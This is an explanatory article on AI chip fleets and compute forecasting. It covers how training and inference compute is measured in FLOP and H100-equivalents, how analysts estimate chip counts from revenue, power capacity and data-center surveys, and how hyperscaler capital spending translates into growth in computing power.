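# How growing fleets of AI chips expand AI services, and what compute spending lets us forecast

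## What AI chips do and how computing power is measured

AI services, from chatbot answers to programming jobs that take a model hours, run in data centers full of AI chips. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video game chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A fleet is all the AI chips that a company, or the world, has installed and working at one time. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

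Forecasters care about fleets of AI chips because each chip has a price, a published speed and a power rating, and its purchase is recorded in the buyer's accounts. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute (computing power used for AI). It measured compute because only compute was easy to quantify, and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown 5× a year.

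### One kind of arithmetic, three uses

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. When a user sends a question to a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The chip multiplies those rows by one matrix after another to get a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Nearly all the work is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, and most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. An AI chip has thousands of simple units for doing this, whereas an ordinary processor (a CPU) has fewer, more complex cores that work through varied instructions.

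Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. The chips run an example through the network, compare the output with the right answer, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. Calculating those contributions takes about twice as much matrix multiplication as running the example through the network, so OpenAI multiplied the computation for a single pass by three when it estimated training compute. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating those attempts is inference, so this stage of training includes both kinds of work.

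Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so the same chips can do both. Google, for example, uses its TPUs for both (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). Developers also need chips for experiments that never reach users, such as trial runs of new methods and small test models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the compute of the largest developers into research, training and inference.

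Discussing OpenAI's portfolio of suppliers in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026) says that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different requirements for chips, networks, power and response time. A company can move chips between uses, but it gets less out of them when they suit the new work less well.

### What flexibility costs

DSIT (2025), the British government's technology department, uses "general-purpose compute" for CPUs that run databases and web services, and puts AI chips in a separate category. Chip journalists often use "general-purpose" differently, to describe an AI chip that its owner can reprogram to train or run many different models. From here on, "general-purpose" has the journalists' meaning.

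The opposite is a chip hard-wired for one model. Taalas, a Toronto startup, builds a model's parameters into the chip's transistors. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for each user, at a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the building cost of conventional hardware. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from the German technology site heise online, reports almost 16,000 tokens a second when the site tried the chatbot, and quotes about 230 for an Nvidia H200 running the same model.

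That ratio of more than 70 overstates how much performance a GPU gives up to be flexible. It compares the speed that one user sees, but a GPU serves many users at once, so the gap in total output is smaller. The HC1 also stores its parameters in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which Bajic concedes lowers the quality of the answers. The power figure, roughly a factor of ten, is probably the better guide, though it is an estimate for a small model from a company that has an interest in selling its chips.

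In exchange, the buyer gets a chip that runs only one model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that a new model requires changes to just two of more than 100 layers and that the redesign takes about two months. That is quick for a chip, but still awkward when developers replace their models several times a year. AMD, which agreed in August to buy Taalas, plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs in larger systems (AMD, 2026). OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for inference, but Friar reports strong results on three different families of models, which places it between a hard-wired chip and a GPU in flexibility. A hard-wired chip increases the volume of service from one model but does not help train the next, so it does not belong in a fleet count used to forecast capability.

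### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication) on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. Much published writing blurs the two by using "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" inconsistently, so the reader has to work out which is meant. For instance, when DSIT counts models trained with more than "100,000 exaFLOPs", it means a total of 10²³ operations. In 2018, OpenAI used another unit for totals, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations done in a day at 10¹⁵ per second, or about 10²⁰.

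To get from chips to a total, multiply the number of chips by the peak rate of each, by the running time in seconds, and by utilization, the fraction of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. OpenAI's own example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, which trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization:

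2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The rougher method's estimate was within about 7% of the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations counted directly from the network's design, but OpenAI warned that the method can easily be off by a factor of two.

The same calculation works at today's scale. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 33% utilization would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a billion times as many as it took to train AlexNet. Training xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known run, took about the same number, though this example is not a reconstruction of how xAI trained it. "Utilization" sometimes means the share of hours in which a chip has any work to do. A chip can be busy all day and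 still achieve only a third of its peak rate, so it is worth checking which meaning a source intends.

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the rate, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Comparing chips from their data sheets can therefore mislead if the listed rates are for different formats. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which is about nine times the H100's 16-bit rate of about 990 trillion.

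H100-equivalents, or H100e, are meant to avoid this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and a Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. So a company with 100,000 H100s, 100,000 TPUv7s and 150,000 Trainium2s has 350,000 chips, equivalent to about 430,000 H100s (100,000 + 230,000 + 100,000).

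The weakness of the unit, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that it relies on specifications on paper. It also leaves out memory. A chip must fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. To produce one token with Llama 3.1 8B at one byte per parameter, an H200 must fetch 8 billion bytes. Its bandwidth is 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so a single user can get at most 600 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. The arithmetic alone, at two operations per parameter, would allow about 124,000. Most of the chip's multiplying power therefore sits idle unless the operator serves many users together, using each fetched parameter for all of them. Taalas removed this bottleneck by putting the parameters where the multiplication happens.

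The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100, but each counts as one H100e because their peak arithmetic rates are the same. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Using this index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6× while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. H100e remains a reasonable unit for training, but growth in H100e can greatly understate growth in the volume of service.

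### Stocks, flows and growth rates

A stock is the amount that exists at a moment, such as the chips in a fleet, while a flow is the amount added over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. The two can grow at different rates, and news reports often confuse them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024.

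Suppose the stock stood at 100 at the end of 2024 and 300 a year later. The flow in 2025 was then 200. If sales merely stayed level in the following year, with no growth at all, the stock would still rise from 300 to 500, or by two thirds. A flat year for chip sales is bad news for chipmakers and still a large expansion of the fleet. (The sum ignores retired chips. Epoch AI's sales data ignore them too, on the grounds that so much of the stock is new, and they include delivered chips that nobody has yet switched on.)

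Sources state growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and a forecaster needs to move between them. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, it multiplies by *g*^(t/12) in *t* months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* ≈ 8.32 / ln *g*

For *g* = 2.5, ln *g* is 0.916 and the doubling time is 9.1 months. For *g* = 5, ln *g* is 1.609 and the doubling time is 5.2 months. To convert a doubling time of *t* months back to annual growth, use *g* = 2^(12/*t*). OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

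| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 21 months | 3.3× |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 16× |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 3.4 months | about 1,500× |

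*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, gives the 2.5× figure, which is the yearly growth in the amount of new capacity added, not in the total installed. Compute for the largest training runs is growing faster, at 5× a year. If both trends held for three years, the largest training runs would grow 125-fold while the supply of new chips grew about 16-fold. Developers can sustain that difference for a while by training for longer or by giving a single run a larger share of the world's chips. They can't do so indefinitely, so a forecast that extends both trends to 2035 needs to address the gap.

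### From spending to better models and more work

AI companies buy chips to get compute. They use some of it for training and experiments, which make models more capable, and the rest for inference, which delivers the service. Customers pay for the service, and the companies use the revenue to buy more chips. Friar describes OpenAI's business as a loop like this, in which better models lead to more demand and growth funds research and infrastructure. A company raising money has reason to describe itself that way, but each link in the loop can be checked separately.

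Each link has its own conversion rate and delay. A dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year, so computing power grows faster than spending on chips. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so money committed today may not become working compute until 2028. Investors and lenders can also fund the fleet in place of customers for some time, so it can grow well ahead of revenue, but it can stop growing if they lose patience.

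A developer can use a larger fleet to build better models or to do more work with the models it has. If it doubles its fleet and gives all the new chips to inference, it can serve about twice as many requests with the same model. If it gives them all to training and experiments instead, its next model will be better than it would otherwise have been, but the number of requests it can serve will not change. In practice, developers divide their chips between these uses, and that division matters as much to a forecast as the size of the fleet.

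Doubling inference compute roughly doubles output, other things equal. A model trained with twice the compute is somewhat better, by an amount that researchers have to measure, and every copy in service has the improvement. A 2.5× increase in compute therefore doesn't mean that AI is 2.5× better, whether the compute is used for inference or training.

The two effects sometimes overlap. A model that spends more tokens reasoning about a hard question often gives a better answer, so inference compute can improve the quality of a service as well as increase its quantity. A better model can also do the same work with fewer tokens. Friar reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding tasks with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. Measured in tokens, the volume of service would fall, even though the customer got the same work or better.

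## Estimating how many AI chips exist and how fast the total grows

Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips they ship, so analysts have to estimate how many AI chips exist. They can divide chipmakers' revenue by the price of a chip, convert the power capacity of data centers into the number of chips it could run, or count data centers using satellite images and permits. Revenue gives the best estimate for the whole world. Power capacity works better for a single company, if the company discloses it, and satellite images are best for predicting which data centers will open in the next year or two.

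### Dividing revenue by price

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. At roughly $37,000 for a B200, that comes to about 300,000 chips. Most buyers choose rack systems, in which each chip runs slightly faster than a B200 sold on its own and counts as 2.5 H100e. The quarter therefore added about 750,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database describes the same calculation for every quarter since 2022. The calculation starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, which the company reports separately from networking. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by its price, taken from press reports and industry analysts.

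Prices are the weakest input to the estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The database's revenue split assigns about $126 billion to those chips, which would mean 5 million of them at Huang's price or 4.2 million at $30,000. The model's estimate is 4.3 million. Its estimate for Blackwell is about 15% below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. Huang gave that figure as 6 million GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each one separately.

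Estimating the number of chips from other makers takes more steps. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that revenue came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that share, or around $12 billion. To estimate a price per chip, Epoch AI's analysts add up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging, then apply Broadcom's profit margin. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

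An error in any step of the estimate can matter. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a January revision raised the estimate of TPU compute by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, mainly because Google had moved to faster models sooner than the analysts had assumed. For Huawei, the database relies on outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI estimates that the typical uncertainty for one chip model in one quarter is a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

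### Converting gigawatts into chips

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into numbers of chips.

The first step is to find how much power each installed chip needs. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 1,275 watts per chip because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Other computing equipment in the building adds about 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts per chip. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s. By the same calculation, a megawatt of older A100s provides about as much computing power as 340 H100s, and a megawatt of B200s provides about as much as 1,200.

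The second step is to work out which chips OpenAI had. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so the capacity it added in a given year probably held the mix that Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. In the 12 months to September 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 1.4 million Hopper chips outside China, 1.5 million B200s and 0.76 million B300s. Together they would need about 6,800 megawatts and provide 7.1 million H100e, or 1,040 per megawatt. Doing this for each year gives:

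| End of year | Power disclosed | Power added | Main chips in the new capacity | H100e per megawatt added | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 200 MW | A100, H100 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 400 MW | H100, H200 | 690 | 376,000 |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1,300 MW | H100, H200, B200, B300 | 1,040 | 1.73 million |

These totals are very close to Epoch AI's estimates of about 100,000, 384,000 and 1.74 million. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, while its computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more work per watt. The full model allows for errors in every input and gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million.

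The most common mistake is to use the wrong kind of power. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts by the H100's 700-watt rating gives 2.7 million chips, over 50% more than the better estimate. The opposite error, an undercount, comes from mistaking the power that reaches the computers for total facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses and is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. If the 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's analysts think there is only a 10% chance that it was.

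World totals have the same ambiguity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. That is close to the chips' combined rated power, but an AI data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

Power figures are also only as reliable as their sources. The best available figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors.

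### Counting data centers

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database built from satellite images and permits. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a good guide to how much computing the building can hold. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Much of what will be running in 2027 is already visible.

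Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) used this kind of evidence in *Datacenters 2027* to dispute the investor Brad Gerstner's hunch that builders would complete only about 25 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, rather than the 43 that SemiAnalysis forecast. They pointed to 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction that were due to add more than 24 gigawatts that year. Some will open late, but the 40 are among several hundred sites at that stage, so 25 gigawatts looks too low.

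Site counts are less reliable for estimating the total, as Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows. Epoch AI's analysts estimated that two large Amazon sites held about 1 million of these chips at the end of 2025, probably all for Anthropic. To estimate the worldwide total, they had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. They first published a total of 2.5 million, then cut it after Amazon said in February 2026 that it had "landed" just over 1.4 million. The estimate for the two sites is compatible with Amazon's figure, so the error probably came from the guessed shares.

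It is safer to treat the total computing capacity at listed sites as a minimum. The sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 table had the equivalent of 7 to 8 million H100 chips running at the start of that month. Chipmakers had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million by December 2025, so most of the world's AI compute was outside those sites.

### The total and its growth

The figure of about 20 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and covers all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. An earlier figure of 15 million, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, still circulates. It dates from early January 2026, before Nvidia and Broadcom had reported their sales for the last months of 2025.

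Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. More recently, You found that the compute sold each quarter had grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI also fitted its trend to quarterly sales, not to the total stock, so the two rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold, from about 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later.

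The stock did grow faster than the additions in 2025, tripling while additions grew 2.7×. A gap like that closes by itself. Suppose that a fleet starts at 2 million H100e, gains 5 million in the first year, and then gains 2.5 times as much each year as the year before:

| Year | Added (millions) | Stock at end of year (millions) | Growth of additions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | | 3.5× |
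| 2 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 2.5× | 2.79× |
| 3 | 31.3 | 50.8 | 2.5× | 2.60× |
| 4 | 78.1 | 128.9 | 2.5× | 2.54× |
| 5 | 195.3 | 324.2 | 2.5× | 2.52× |

If additions grow by a constant factor *g*, then each year's stock equals *g* times the previous year's stock plus a constant *c*, which depends only on the starting values. Dividing by the previous year's stock gives

growth of stock = *g* + *c* / previous stock

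In the table, *c* is 2 million. As the stock grows, *c* becomes negligible by comparison, and the stock's growth settles at 2.5×.

The table's first three years are close to the real fleet at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. A better estimate for 2026 starts from the last quarter of 2025, the latest with a full breakdown. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100e in that quarter, or 65.5% of the total, so all the makers together shipped about 4.5 million. If additions grow 2.5× a year, or about 1.26× a quarter, the four quarters of 2026 would add 5.7, 7.1, 8.9 and 11.2 million, bringing the total sold to about 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of the year. The year-end total would be 48 million if additions grow 2× a year and 57 million if they grow 3×.

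Two published figures support the estimate. Li found that 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year, which also gives about 42 million if that year ended in September. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* implies that TPUs supplied 22% of the projected third-quarter total, about the same as Google's share in Voronoi's figures. The second check is weaker because TPU shipments had doubled in a single quarter, so Google's share may well have risen.

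For forecasts, 2.5× a year is a better starting point than 3.3×, which only another surge like that of 2023 would justify. Over three years, 2.5× compounds to about 16×, while 3.3× compounds to 36×. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

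### Sold chips and running chips

All these totals count chips sold or delivered, which buyers then need time to install. If installation takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. If it takes six months, the estimate falls to about 12 million.

If a stock of chips multiplies by *g* each year and there is a lag of *L* years before chips start operating, the share in operation is roughly *g*^(−*L*). With *g* = 3, that share is 76% for a lag of a quarter and 58% for a lag of half a year. For a given lag, the faster a fleet grows, the larger the share that is not yet operating. It therefore matters whether a source counts chips as "sold", "shipped" or "delivered", which all describe a larger number than "operational". Amazon's "landed" could mean either delivered or operational.

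There is limited evidence on how long the lag is. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. But the full delay is longer than the installation time, because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers and can record the revenue before a data center receives anything. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters in its models.

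In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, Ed Zitron (2026) argues that many of the chips sold are uninstalled. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which means that working chips were scarce. This doesn't show whether he is right, because a backlog of uninstalled chips would also make working chips scarcer. Better coverage of data centers would be more useful for checking his claim.

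A steady delay moves the whole curve later without changing the growth rate, but a lengthening delay slows growth. On the estimates above, a constant delay of one quarter means the running fleet grew from 16 million to 42 million during 2026, or 2.6×. If the delay had lengthened from one quarter to two over the year, the running fleet would have reached only about 33 million, or 2.1×.

### The largest single site

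The record for the most compute at one site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by May 2026. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, was due to retake the record in July with 1.1 million at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI still listed as the world's largest site in November. The company's target for Colossus 2 is about 1.4 million, which is only a few percent of the world's fleet.

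The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, which is 2.3× a year. Compute has grown faster, at 3.3× a year, because compute per watt has improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found slower growth over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year.

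The seven-month doubling may not last. If it continued from Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, the largest site would have about 6.5 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's analysts expect the largest site by then to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Another project could still surpass Hyperion, but one that starts now would have little more than a year to do so.

### Partial databases and mismatched formats

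The record for one site and the 3.3× trend in world sales both have a doubling time of seven months, so they are easy to confuse. The global trend comes from chip sales, which cover most of the market. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, mistakenly attributed a seven-month doubling of global capacity to Epoch AI's databases of data centers and GPU clusters, noting that these cover 10–20% of the world's cluster performance.

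The total in a partial database grows both when the world adds compute and when the database covers more of it. If the world's compute grows 2.5× in a year while a database's coverage doubles from 22% to 44%, the database's total will grow fivefold. Epoch AI's data center explorer had reached 44% of global compute by September 2026, with 86 sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so even a complete list of American sites would miss more than a quarter of the total. Duplicate rows can also inflate a total, as in the June table of data centers, where a test entry repeats Google's Omaha site.

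Mismatched number formats can also distort a fleet count. A million B200s in rack systems are about 2.5 million H100e, but dividing their 4-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate would double that to about 5 million. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" rates, which are twice the ordinary "dense" rates because they assume the chip can skip half the multiplications, those where one of the numbers is zero. A quick test is to divide a source's H100e total by its number of chips, which should give about 2.5 for a fleet of B200s and B300s.

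## Turning spending figures into computing power

Estimates of chip sales end with the latest quarter, but companies tell investors what they plan to spend next. A forecaster can use those plans to estimate how much computing power buyers will add. Most of the planned spending is reported as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that own very large data centers.

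### The spending identity

The compute that buyers get equals what they spend on chips multiplied by price-performance, the computing rate that a dollar of chip spending buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute bought = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance

Companies don't report how much they spend on AI chips, so forecasters usually put capex in its place. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars* found that capex at the five hyperscalers named above had grown 70% a year since early 2023. Price-performance has grown 49% a year over about the same period, so

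1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

That matches the observed 2.5× yearly growth in the compute of chips sold each quarter. The match is a real test because the capex figures come from company accounts, while the compute figures come from estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the compute sold by its own estimates of chip spending, so using those estimates instead of capex would guarantee a match.

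The match is also slightly lucky. The 49% is in constant dollars, while capex is not adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, price-performance grew 45% a year. The measure also multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. For most chips the choice of format makes no difference, because halving the bits doubles the rate. But the 4-bit rate of Nvidia's GB300 is three times its 8-bit rate, so it scores about 50% higher on this measure than in H100e.

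Recalculating with 8-bit rates gives price-performance growth of about 40% a year in constant dollars, or 36% without the inflation adjustment. The 2025 figures support this correction. Chip spending rose 63% that year and Epoch AI's price-performance measure rose 91%, which together would mean 3.1 times as much new compute as in 2024. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), new compute was actually 2.7 times the 2024 amount, which matches the 8-bit calculation.

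A longer record gives a similar rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that 16-bit performance had doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s, while release prices had doubled about every five years. Performance therefore grew 62% a year and prices 15%, so performance per dollar grew about 41% a year. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so bandwidth per dollar grew about 7% a year. Inference that depends on memory bandwidth has therefore become cheaper much more slowly than the growth in 16-bit performance per dollar suggests.

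If price-performance grows 36% a year instead of 49%, the identity gives 2.3× annual growth in computing power instead of 2.5×. The difference is within the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's 90% range for price-performance growth is 36% to 66%.

### Why price-performance moves in steps

A chip's speed doesn't change after its launch, and its price usually changes little. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Average price-performance therefore rises mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, shows the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

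| Quarter | Blackwell's share of chip spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Q3 2024 | 0% | 1.03 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. By the end of 2025 most of the switch to newer chips was over, and the average rose only 2% in the last quarter. The next big step depends on Nvidia's Rubin chips, so a forecast for 2027 requires an estimate of how quickly they will ship. The 49% trend is a reasonable guide over three years but a poor one for any single year, because chips bought in 2024 were 23% better per dollar than those bought in 2023, while the gain in 2025 was 91%.

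Buyers can also raise the average by switching suppliers. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the table's scale and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3, partly because Google gets its TPUs at close to manufacturing cost, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Google's share of the market grows, the average will rise even if no chip improves.

### What the companies spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of company results, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capex at four hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2026. The Microsoft figures for the quarter are the total minus the other three companies' capex.

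| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Company guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion |

Google's own statement to investors gives the same $51.4 billion and the same guidance. The total is harder to reconcile with the companies' plans. The four spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter. Google and Meta need $112–132 billion of that to reach their targets, leaving about $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft, which spent about $124 billion in the third quarter. The mismatch is more likely to come from a difference in what is counted than from a sudden cut,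 because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes leases. If Amazon and Microsoft repeat their third-quarter spending, the year's total by Fitzgerald's count will be about $750–770 billion.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, covers nine companies: these four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that their capital spending would rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and a further 60% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

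The 106% growth figure looks too high. It implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI counted nearly $500 billion for only five of them. TrendForce probably now includes some spending that it left out of its 2025 total. The 84% growth in the third quarter is a safer figure for 2026.

TrendForce has also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (TrendForce, 2025) covered eight companies. By May 2026, the forecast was $830 billion for those eight plus ByteDance (TrendForce, 2026). Extending the past trend in spending worked better. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's extrapolation for five hyperscalers gave $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

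Applied to TrendForce's 60%, the identity gives the following growth in compute bought in 2027:

1.60 × 1.49 ≈ 2.4

If buyers add about 33 million H100e in 2026, as the sales trend suggests, they would add about 79 million in 2027. The 2027 figure depends on compute per dollar of capex rising as much as the trend implies.

### Buildings and ordinary servers

Much of a company's capex is not spent on AI chips. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An H100e costs about $15,000, based on a $37,000 B200 that counts as 2.5 H100e. If the data center holds about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, like the capacity OpenAI added in 2025, its chips would cost about $15 billion, or 40% of the total. Dividing the whole $38 billion by the price of a chip would overstate the number of chips by a factor of 2.5.

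Chip spending grows at the same rate as capex only if chips' share of capex stays constant. If capex grows 70% while that share falls from 40% to 35%, chip spending grows 49% (1.70 × 35/40), and the compute bought grows 2.2× instead of 2.5×.

Some companies disclose how they divide their capital spending. Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Microsoft spent roughly two thirds of its capital spending in the quarter to June on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to the technology site BTW Media. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, so about a third went elsewhere.

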